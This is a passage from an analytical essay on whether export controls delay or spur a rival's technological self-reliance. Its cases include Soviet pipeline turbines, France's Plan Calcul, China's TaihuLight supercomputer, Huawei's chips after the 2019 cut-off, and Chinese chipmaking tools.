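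Even a few months mattered, because the CIA expected the pipeline to save $15 to $20 on every ton of oil that would otherwise go to the Soviet border by rail. At the 15 million tons planned for 1965, the savings would be $225 million to $300 million a year. Shipments in 1963 were probably well below that, and the dollar figures depend on an official exchange rate.

Soviet leaders decided to make their own wide pipe long before NATO embargoed it. *Modernization of the USSR Pipe Industry in the 1950s* (Zapariy and Zaitseva, 2025) uses Soviet archives to trace the effort to a party decision of December 1954. In April 1958 a senior official warned that without new factories the country would make only 1.18 million tons of large-diameter pipe in 1963, less than half of what it needed. That October, four years before the embargo, the leadership secretly approved buying 360,000 tons of 40-inch pipe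 abroad, and equipment for two plants, each able to make at least 500,000 tons a year. The plan for self-reliance therefore depended on buying Western machinery.

The plan largely worked. Zapariy and Zaitseva report that the Soviet Union led the world in pipe production from the 1960s and made a third of the world's output by the late 1980s, which they credit to the preparations of the 1950s. The embargo may have added some urgency, and Moscow also had help from its allies. The CIA's *New Rumanian Capacity May Be Alleviating the Soviet Deficit* (1963) pointed to a new source of 40-inch pipe in Romania within months. Although the Soviet Union led the world in total tonnage, around 1980 it again agreed to buy pipe from Western Europe, this time for a gas pipeline.

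### Turbines for Soviet gas

Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs a compressor station roughly every 120 km. Soviet stations mostly drove their compressors with gas turbines, which burn gas from the pipeline. The widest lines needed turbines of at least 10 megawatts (MW), and models of 16 or 25 MW made the stations much cheaper to build.

Soviet factories made a 10 MW turbine that weighed nearly as much as an American one of 25 MW. Engineers assembled prototypes of larger models during the 1970s, but none went into serial production. The Soviet Union instead imported 284 Western turbines that decade, which supplied about a third of the power its widest gas lines needed.

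The CIA's *USSR* (1984), a study of pipeline turbines, found that imports were one reason for the lack of progress on Soviet turbines. The gas ministry preferred Western turbines and the state planners were willing to pay for them, so senior officials had little reason to push the Soviet design groups, which were duplicating each other's work and fighting over responsibilities. The dependence claim predicts this result. The turbine case is much better evidence for the claim than the history of Soviet computers, because the Soviet Union really did buy a large share of the turbines it used.

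Between 1979 and 1982 Moscow negotiated deals to sell Siberian gas to Western Europe through a new pipeline. It ordered 120 pipeline turbines of 25 MW each from Italian, West German and British firms, which would build them to an American design with rotors from General Electric. In December 1981, after the communist government in Poland imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American sales of energy equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to European firms that used American technology.

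The Congressional Research Service (1982) described two camps in Washington. One wanted to stop or delay the pipeline by any available method. The other thought it was too late for that and wanted to make Western Europe less vulnerable to a cut in Soviet gas. European governments had an economic reason to resist, because orders for Soviet pipelines might total $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, enough to decide whether some industries prospered or went into recession.

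The European governments resisted openly. The newspaper article *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.* reported that a French freighter had left Le Havre for the Soviet port of Riga in August 1982 with three compressors on board. The United States responded by banning exports of American goods and technology to the two French manufacturers. Britain, West Germany and Italy told their firms to fulfil their contracts anyway. The United States lifted the sanctions that November.

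The sanctions had little effect on the export pipeline. While they were in force, the CIA's *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports* predicted that the compressors would arrive one or two years late, but that harsh conditions in Siberia would delay construction by about as long, so the missing compressors would not hold it up. Another CIA forecast, *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, judged that Moscow would most likely have a French firm make 40 of the rotors. By June 1984 workers had laid the pipe and were building the compressor stations. The original 120 turbines arrived between 1983 and 1985.

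The effect on Soviet turbine-making was larger. Moscow started a crash programme, and the CIA estimated that the combined power of the 10, 16 and 25 MW turbines produced each year rose from about 1,000 MW in 1981 to 2,100 MW in 1983. The press report *Soviets Said to Dash West's Hope for Massive Deal* reported that Western firms should no longer expect orders for compressor stations on five more pipelines, because Moscow would build its own turbines.

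Soviet newspapers boasted that engineers had developed one of the new turbines, a converted airliner engine, in six weeks. The CIA called this propaganda because the redesign had begun about 1979. The table lists the work done before the embargo alongside the reliability figures that the CIA later collected from Soviet journals for *USSR* (1988).

| Turbine | Work before the embargo | Performance by 1986–87 |
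|---|---|---|
| GTN-16 (16 MW) | First prototype assembled in 1979 | Ran 620 hours on average before an unplanned shutdown; out of service 45% of the time |
| GPA-Ts-16 (16 MW, from an airliner engine) | Prototype finished in February 1981 | Needed a factory overhaul after 10,000–11,000 hours, against 41,000 for American turbines of this type in the 1970s |
| GTN-25 (25 MW) | First model assembled in 1977–79 | Ran 526 hours on average before a failure; designers had expected about 3,000 |

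The CIA wrote in 1984 that without the embargo the Soviet effort "might have continued to flounder". This is unusually direct evidence for the self-reliance claim, but the embargo doesn't explain the whole increase. Moscow planned to lay 20,000 km of its widest gas pipeline in 1981–85, up from 9,000 km in the previous five years, so it would have had to make more of its own turbines even with the 120 imported ones.

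Moscow took factories away from other work to build the extra turbines. Plants delayed turbines for power stations and chemical works, and suppliers to the nuclear industry, which was already behind schedule, had to make turbine parts. The haste also made the turbines worse. Factories began serial production before engineers had finished testing the prototypes, and more than 200 later modifications to the GTN-25 did not substantially improve it. Each repair of a GTN-25 cost about 350,000 roubles. An editor of the Soviet gas industry's journal thought neither GTN model was worth fixing and called for a new generation.

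Still, the new turbines provided nearly half the power on two large domestic pipelines, and the CIA knew of no Soviet imports of pipeline turbines after the original 120. On the export line, where reliability mattered most to foreign customers, Moscow kept to its first plan, and imported turbines provided over 80% of the power. By 1988 Moscow had already made enquiries with Western suppliers, and the CIA expected it to go back to them if failures began to threaten oil exports or electricity.

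The embargo also tested how much leverage past sales had given the United States. An American firm had a contract to supply spare parts for 242 turbines in Soviet pipelines, and Soviet factories could not make the parts exposed to the hottest gas. Soviet officials repeatedly asked for deliveries to resume. But the Soviets normally kept enough parts for several years, and the CIA found no evidence that the shortage had interfered with any pipeline, although it probably delayed some maintenance. To give Washington leverage, a cutoff would have had to last longer than the eleven months its allies would tolerate.

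### France and the Plan Calcul

In April 1964 the United States adopted a policy of refusing to supply equipment that would directly help a country build strategic nuclear weapons outside NATO's command. France was the obvious target, because it had tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and its weapons designers wanted large American computers to simulate explosions.

Two years later President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to give France its own computer industry. The American refusal was one of its causes, but France already had other reasons. General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, cites a government note on Bull from January 1964, three months before the American policy, and several official studies of the computer industry from 1965. De Gaulle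 wanted national independence in many fields, and he would probably have supported a French computer firm even without the quarrel over weapons.

The state's chosen firm, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), combined smaller French computer businesses. One of its first large machines was an American design made under licence. The government had hoped to run CII like an ordinary company and avoid what the history calls an arsenal system, in which the state pays for an industry and buys its products. But officials became CII's source of money, its main entrepreneur and a customer. In 1973 CII joined Unidata, a European alliance with Siemens and Philips. Two years later the French government pulled out and merged CII with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

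France did not develop its own replacement for the computers that Washington had refused to sell it. According to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, the French Atomic Energy Commission wanted a Control Data 7600 for nuclear weapons research in 1976, a decade after the Plan Calcul began, and the French government attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to it. Kissinger recommended an exception to the 1964 policy, arguing that the French weapons programme was now so advanced that a refusal would do little more than slow it somewhat, and might make Paris less willing to cooperate on military matters and on controlling nuclear exports.

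His memorandum also shows that the refusal was incomplete. He expected that if Washington said no, the French would try combining several less powerful American computers they already owned. France had exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. Better computers might have let it do so sooner, but nobody has shown by how much, and designing the bomb involved many other difficulties.

### Intel's processors and Sunway TaihuLight

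In February 2015 the Commerce Department stopped four Chinese organisations from receiving Intel technology because it was concerned that they were using supercomputers for nuclear research. *International HPC Activities* (2016), a survey by Dongarra, one of the academics who run the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, lists the four organisations. They included the National University of Defense Technology, which had built the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-2, and the centre in Guangzhou that housed it. Tianhe-2 used Intel processors throughout. It ran at 33.9 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), and its builders planned to upgrade it to about 100.

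In June 2016, sixteen months later, a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place. It reached 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. The director of the Wuxi centre said it was the first top-ranked Chinese machine built completely on homegrown processors, according to TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine*. It was more than twice as energy-efficient as any other computer in the top ten. The whole project, including the building and software, cost 1.8 billion yuan, or about $280 million.

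Washington's refusal did not start the work that produced TaihuLight. Engineers cannot design a new processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and assemble the machine in sixteen months. TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, came from a line that Chinese designers had been developing for years with money from a national chip programme. An earlier computer in the same series, Sunway BlueLight, was running on 16-core Chinese processors in 2011. The line therefore began at least four years before the refusal, and probably much earlier, since BlueLight's chips also took time to design.

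Tianhe-2, the machine that Washington actually targeted, is a better test. In September 2016 Dongarra expected its 100-petaflop upgrade in 2017, with Chinese processors and accelerators. The upgraded machine did not enter the ranking until June 2018, at 61.4 petaflops, almost twice its earlier speed. Its builders had replaced Intel's accelerators with a Chinese design but kept the old Intel processors.

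TaihuLight's ranking also overstated its usefulness. The TOP500 list uses a test called Linpack, which solves a very large set of equations. Linpack uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, so a computer with slow memory can still score well. Many scientific programs use a number only once or twice before fetching another. In practice, TaihuLight's processor spent much of its time waiting for data, because it could perform 22.4 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte, compared with about 7 for Intel's newest comparable chip.

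A second test, HPCG, measures this weakness by solving equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. TaihuLight achieved 74% of its theoretical peak speed on Linpack but only 0.3% on HPCG. Supercomputers typically achieve only a few per cent of their peak on HPCG.

Software was the other problem. Each SW26010 has 260 cores, of which four manage the work and 256 do most of the calculating. An existing program would run without changes, but only on the four managing cores, so it would be slow. To use the other 256, programmers had to reorganise the code. Ten people did this for an atmospheric model, which grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000. The Wuxi centre employed 20 specialists to help its users with such work.

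Laboratories that could put in the effort got good results. By September 2016 researchers had 35 applications running on TaihuLight, six of them on the entire machine. Three of that year's six finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, had used it. But other Chinese computer centres were not switching to Sunway processors. Going by Dongarra's figures, Intel chips ran at least 120 of the roughly 167 Chinese machines in the ranking, so Intel had lost a prestigious customer but could still sell to most of its Chinese market.

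The refusal did change what Chinese planners wanted next. Dongarra described the new attitude as "Anything but from the US", and reported that China's five-year plan at the time called for a computer ten times as fast as TaihuLight with no American chips. Before 2015 China had developed its own processors while still buying Intel's for its flagship machine, but afterwards it had less reason to trust that it could keep doing both.

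### Working, narrow and failed substitutes

Soviet pipe could replace Western pipe in ordinary use, and factories made it in huge quantities. TaihuLight was a narrower substitute, serving laboratories that could rewrite their programs and tolerate slow memory. CII made working computers but could not survive as an independent company, even with the state's help. The Soviet turbines fall somewhere between the pipe and TaihuLight. The CIA called them "suitable—if imperfect" in 1984, before their worst faults were public, and they moved gas through domestic pipelines for years.

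How much these differences matter depends on the buyer. A weapons laboratory may need only one fast machine and can pay specialists to make it usable. A commercial computer maker needs thousands of customers, who could buy from someone else. CII's failure is therefore little evidence of whether France could have built a single large computer for its bomb designers. Huawei, which needed substitutes for its phones and later its AI chips, has faced a problem closer to CII's, although controls on its rivals have given it customers that CII never had.

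The turbines are the only case here in which a refusal clearly sped up a substitute, and prototypes already existed. Political pressure and diverted factories doubled production in two years, but they could not replace the years of testing that the CIA thought a reliable turbine needed. Soviet pipeline operators ended up doing much of that testing themselves.

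## Huawei after the American cut-off of 2019

At the end of 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. The term "7-nanometre" names a manufacturing generation, and a lower number means more transistors fit into the same area. Both companies designed their own processors and paid TSMC in Taiwan to make them. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, used legally licensed American design software, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

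Huawei had caught up with the best designers of phone chips while it was free to buy American chips. That counts against the claim that sales weaken a rival's industry, at least in chip design. Huawei had also started on AI, releasing the first version of CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018. ITIF (2025) notes that TSMC was making Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. But neither Huawei nor any other Chinese company had a factory that could make such chips.

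The Chinese state also started its chip funds in 2014 and had made self-sufficiency in chips a leading industrial goal by 2015. CSIS thinks the decisive change came in 2018, when Washington put export controls on ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company. After that, Beijing treated chips as a matter of national security, and state support for the industry passed $100 billion.

### Three rules in fifteen months

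The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, saying that the company had sold technology to Iran in violation of American sanctions, then lied to officials and destroyed evidence. American officials also worried about Huawei's equipment in 5G mobile networks. PBS News' *U.S. jury finds Chinese tech giant Huawei guilty of conspiracy* (2026) reported that a federal jury convicted Huawei in November 2026 of bank fraud and of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Huawei says the verdicts have no merit.

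The listing stopped less trade than it appeared to. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei many kinds of advanced chips because they made them outside the United States, where the rules did not apply. Meanwhile, HiSilicon designed replacements for American chips and had foreign factories make them. People in the industry told CSIS that American chipmakers were selling less to Huawei because of these replacements, rather than the listing itself. Huawei had a year's warning before the United States tightened the rules, and used the time to replace American designs. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, called this an "indigenization effort" that still depended on American technology.

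In May 2020 Washington exploited that dependence with a rule forbidding factories anywhere in the world to use American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC relied heavily on American machines, so it had to stop making these chips. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed and made abroad, and it bought enormous numbers of them before Washington extended the rule in August 2020 to every chip made with American technology.

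Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department still approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for companies that supplied Huawei. A licence doesn't guarantee a sale, but the figure gives an idea of how much business these suppliers had at stake.

The cut-off still did severe damage. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. It had sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. Part of this drop occurred because Huawei had sold most of its consumer phone business, which became a separate company called Honor. It also sold its Intel-based server business. These sales let it save its stockpiled chips for network equipment and expensive phones.

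Huawei's dependence gave Washington leverage. Reagan's turbine embargo in 1982 had done much less harm, partly because European governments told their firms to ignore it, whereas TSMC obeyed the American restrictions. Washington had this leverage because Huawei could not replace TSMC as a manufacturer, but buying from TSMC had not kept HiSilicon weak. Washington also used up much of its leverage over Huawei by using it, since a customer that has already lost its supplier has little reason to stay loyal.

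### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched a 5G phone, the Mate 60 Pro, on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, was visiting China. HiSilicon designed the phone's 7-nanometre processor and SMIC made it. Brookings concludes that Huawei had recovered from the ban and could offer products fully competitive with American ones.

The processor was well designed, and CSIS rates it as at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre generation. Huawei had put the 5G modem on the same chip as the main processor, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years. But TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so in manufacturing Huawei had returned to the level it had been buying from TSMC five years earlier.

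Huawei's phone sales only partly recovered. It expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chips. Analysts with ties to its suppliers reported a target of 60 million for 2024, a quarter of what it had sold in 2019.

It is hard to say how much of this Huawei owed to the cut-off. SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips, for cryptocurrency mining, by July 2022. It had been working on the process behind the Mate 60 Pro since at least early 2020, a few months before Washington stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, so it would probably have reached 7 nanometres anyway. But the cut-off gave SMIC Huawei as a customer. In March 2023 the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two makers of chip equipment at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively in charge. Huawei would have had much less reason to take on that job if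 TSMC had still been making its chips.

The phone also relied on a good deal of foreign technology. Its memory chips came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it no longer did business with Huawei and was investigating how Huawei had got the chips. SMIC's factory ran on American machines, spare parts and materials. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese equipment makers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs. HiSilicon most likely designed the processor with a pirated copy of American design software. Huawei had announced its own design tools only in March 2023, and only for the older 14-nanometre generation.

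Huawei's next phones used more Chinese parts. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* counts 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones in the Pura 70 series. That is progress, but the count excludes the foreign machines and software that Chinese suppliers used to make their parts.

### AI chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

TSMC stopped making the first version of the Ascend 910 in 2020, so its successors, the 910B and 910C, should have come from Chinese factories. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for them in 2023 and 2024, while CSIS puts the number at two million. The 910B uses one die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and the 910C uses two. Huawei placed the orders through shell companies, and TSMC stopped working for those companies when it discovered the fraud. The research firm Epoch AI values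 the silicon at roughly $500 million.

On either count, the Taiwanese dies could have gone into most of the Ascend chips made in this period. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025, which would have needed about 1.5 million dies before allowing for losses in assembly. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of these chips. If he is right, TSMC made most of the chips that seemed to show how fast Huawei had replaced it.

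An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on this memory took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them went to Huawei. When analysts took apart a Huawei 910C, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified this memory as the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

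The shortage affected what Huawei made in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with memory from several sources:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
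| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. If they are roughly right, a third of Huawei's chips for the year depend on foreign memory, and another half use memory too slow for some kinds of work. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

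### A growing business in a protected market

Huawei's chip business has nonetheless kept growing. Fox News reports chip revenue of $7.5 billion in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, an increase of 60%. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* attributes the same figures to AI chips alone and cites them as proof that Washington "incubated" the industry it had tried to hold back. Revenue is growing more slowly than Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips, which could reflect a shift towards chips with cheaper memory.

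Huawei has many customers for its Ascend AI systems. *Huawei Releases New-Generation AI Computing Infrastructure* (Dong and Bai, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, says that internet companies, telecoms operators, banks, schools and hospitals use the large ones. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecasts that Huawei and its Chinese competitors will soon hold almost all of the home market. But a company can win a market with a much worse product if customers cannot buy the better one.

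The state also gives Huawei money directly, including grants of 7.3 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in 2023. That is small compared with Huawei's research budget, which now exceeds $27 billion a year (Stan, 2026, *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*). The budget covers phones and networks as well as chips, and it is more than twice the chip revenue expected for 2026, so Huawei's older businesses have probably paid for much of the work on Ascend. Guaranteed orders and state money for suppliers such as SMIC may well have helped more than the grants.

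If the self-reliance argument is right, these customers should also improve Huawei's software, CANN, by using it. Li (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 960 Supernode Makes an Early Appearance*, reports that CANN now has more than 5,000 active developers a month and that for the first time most of them, 61%, work outside Huawei. That is some evidence for the prediction, but about 3,000 outside developers is a small community for a platform meant to replace Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks this cycle of use and repair has only begun. It puts CANN years behind CUDA and notes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

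### Huawei and Nvidia compared

Jensen Huang has called China "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. ChinaTalk asked McGuire to assess that remark in its *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In a written comparison from December 2025, McGuire found that Nvidia's best chip could do about five times as many calculations per second as Huawei's. He expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027, based on the two companies' published plans.

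His estimate of total computing power also depends on how many chips each company makes. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million in 2025, in line with a statement by Huang, and that its output would grow by 50% a year. For Huawei, his middle case followed the highest public estimates, 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, and his generous case doubled both. The generous case gave Huawei 18% as many chips as Nvidia in 2025 but only about 5% of the computing power, because its chips were much weaker on average. In the middle case its share was under 3%.

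The method relies on specifications, and a chip can perform better or worse in use than on paper. McGuire thinks real tests would make Huawei look worse. On paper, Huawei's 910C has about 80% of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well. Huawei does connect many more chips into one fast system, 384 in its CloudMatrix against 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well they work. Huawei also keeps up on memory, where the Ascend 950DT moves about as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

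A year later, his forecasts can be checked against estimates. The 2026 column uses Epoch AI's figures, except for the date of the Ascend 960, which Huawei announced in September.

| Subject | McGuire's forecast, December 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips in 2025 | 400,000, or 800,000 in the generous case | About 800,000 |
| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million in the generous case | About 1.5 million |
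| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | About 4% in the generous case | Just under 4% |
| Power of the new Ascend 950 | Less than the 910C | About half an H100, so less than the 910C |
| First Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200 | Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027 | Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 |

McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. Huawei made about twice as many in 2025 as his middle case projected, and it is on course to exceed that case by half in 2026. But he was right about Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, because he had allowed for higher production. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output in 2026. The extra chips in 2025 are also weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because so many of them could have contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

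The Ascend 950 is a better guide than the 910C to what China can make, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend much more on SMIC for it. Huawei made its two dies much smaller, at about 400 square millimetres each against 665 in the 910C. A single defect can ruin a die, so smaller dies reduce losses at SMIC, which has more defects because it has to print chips without EUV machines. The 950, the first Ascend since 2020 to rely mainly on a Chinese factory, was therefore weaker than the 910C.

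In September 2026 Huawei then brought its timetable forward, saying that the 960DT, the version of its next chip meant for training models, would be ready three quarters early and twice as powerful as the 950. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that a second version, the 960PR, will also be twice as fast as expected at low-precision arithmetic, which suits many AI models. If the 960DT arrives on time, McGuire's seventeenfold gap would shrink to roughly thirteenfold, because his figure assumed that the 910C would still be Huawei's most powerful chip. Nvidia may also be late with some of its 2027 systems. Still, the 960DT would only match the processing power of an H100, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping that chip. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took the new dates into account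 and still expect Huawei to be about four years behind through 2030.

Huawei's systems have grown more slowly than it planned. In 2025 it announced one system with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips and another with 15,488 Ascend 960s. But the 960 system it launched in September 2026 takes 4,096 chips, and Dong and Bai put the previous generation's maximum at 1,024. Larger versions may still follow. Huawei has sold more of its older systems, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that over 1,000 systems with the 910C are in use. At 384 chips each, they would contain about 400,000 chips.

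*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures to study Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It estimates that the centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### "Pass on our thanks to him"

In an interview published in November 2026, Huawei's founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, asked the New York Times to "pass on our thanks" to Donald Trump, the president who began the cut-off. Ren said that the pressure had made Huawei "a company of our own country", and that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. He has obvious reasons to present the sanctions as a failure, but people without his interests agree with him. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, a report for ITIF, calls Huawei more innovative than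 it was before the sanctions and argues that they also harmed its former American suppliers.

Before 2020 Huawei sent its best chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan to be made. It now sends them to SMIC in China, and its orders help Chinese makers of memory and equipment to improve. Huawei would probably not have moved this work to China nearly as soon if it could have stayed with TSMC. In that sense the cut-off did speed up self-reliance, although HiSilicon, the Ascend line and the state's chip funds all existed before it.

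But Ren's thanks leave out what Huawei could have made with TSMC's help. In 2018 Huawei was using the same factories as Apple, and with continued access it could now be making Ascend chips with the same processes as Nvidia. Instead it uses SMIC, whose best process, by Epoch AI's figures, fits half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the one used for Nvidia's newest chips. If Huawei still bought from TSMC, it would be more dependent on foreigners but probably a more dangerous competitor to Nvidia. Those who oppose the cut-off because it strengthened Huawei have to explain why Huawei would have been weaker with access to TSMC.

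Revenue of $12 billion shows that Chinese customers are buying a substitute for Nvidia's chips in large amounts, but not that they would choose it if the prices were the same. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, conceded in 2025 that gaps remained with Nvidia "in terms of individual chips and ecosystems", according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*.

Huawei's long-term answer is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to make up for its larger transistors. Huawei reports that its first phone processor of this kind, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area and uses 41% less power. A phone chip is small and runs cool, so it is much easier to stack than an AI chip. Huawei plans to use the technique in an Ascend AI chip in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips.

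## Chipmaking machines: what China could buy and what it could not

Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's largely because SMIC prints them with older machines than TSMC uses. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines and has never sold one to China. For years, Chinese factories could buy most other foreign chipmaking machines, so we can compare how Chinese toolmakers did on the types of machine China could import and the types it could not.

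### How a factory prints a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 cm across. The factory builds circuits on the wafer in dozens of layers, repeating much the same steps for each. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film, and another machine adds a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, leaving the pattern, and an etching tool cuts into the film wherever it is bare. Other tools clean the wafer, inspect it, or implant charged atoms that change how the silicon conducts.

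The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about k × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and hold water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is 36 nanometres in theory and about 38 in practice. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print lines as narrow as about 13 nanometres.

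The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide, too narrow for a single DUV exposure, but engineers can split the pattern into parts and print them one after another. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, but used EUV for the next full generation, 5-nanometre, in 2020. Each extra round of printing takes machine time and can spoil the chip. If 20 layers each need two extra rounds, and each round ruins 1% of the chips, the factory loses about a third of them.

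### What China had built before the controls

China set up its first national chip fund in 2014. ITIF quotes the historian Chris Miller's estimate that in nearly every year since then, Chinese governments at all levels have invested about as much as the whole American CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, called for the country to supply 40% of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Analysts usually apply those targets to chips.

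China missed the 2020 target by a wide margin. According to the research firm IC Insights, factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made chips worth 16.7% of what the country used in 2021. ITIF says Beijing aims to reach 70% by the end of this decade, so the deadline seems to have slipped by about five years. The Asia Society commentary that defends the controls says China lost billions to waste and fraud.

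Some parts of the programme did much better. SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips were on sale three months before the American controls of October 2022. As early as 2015, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on one class of etching machine because China could already make comparable ones.

But CSIS reports that Beijing had put most of its money into chip factories because it assumed it could keep buying Western technology. It has since committed far more to research. The controls probably explain much of that shift, but not the progress before it.

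### EUV, DUV and etching compared

In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. Japan and the Netherlands began to restrict advanced tools in July and September 2023, but China could still buy many DUV models. China could buy etching and deposition tools openly until October 2022, when American firms began to need licences to supply factories that made advanced chips.

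| Machine | What China could buy | Chinese versions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Nothing | A prototype that has made no chips |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Nearly every model until 2023, and many since | Production has just begun, at about five machines a year |
| Etching and deposition | Nearly everything until October 2022 | At or near the frontier, but too few to replace all foreign tools quickly |

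China did not get furthest with EUV, the machine it could never buy, as a simple version of the self-reliance claim would predict. Open sales also didn't keep Chinese etching tools weak, which contradicts a simple version of the dependence claim. The order in the table mostly follows how hard the machines are to build, and comparing types of machine can't separate that from the effect of policy.

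DUV lithography gives some support to the claim that selling technology to a rival keeps it dependent. SMEE, a state-backed Shanghai company, has worked on lithography since 2002, but Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, dates the start of Chinese immersion DUV production to this summer. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. While Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines, they had little reason to risk their production on a local one, so local engineers had few chances to find and fix faults. But Chinese etching tools improved despite the same foreign competition, so the slower progress in lithography may also reflect its greater difficulty.

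### Chinese toolmakers since 2022

According to CSIS, the October 2022 controls aimed to cut China off from high-end chips, stop it from making its own, and deny its toolmakers Western components. Prices for some chips jumped and Chinese firms cut jobs. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on foreign tools. IO+ reports that they bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are probably now running in China.

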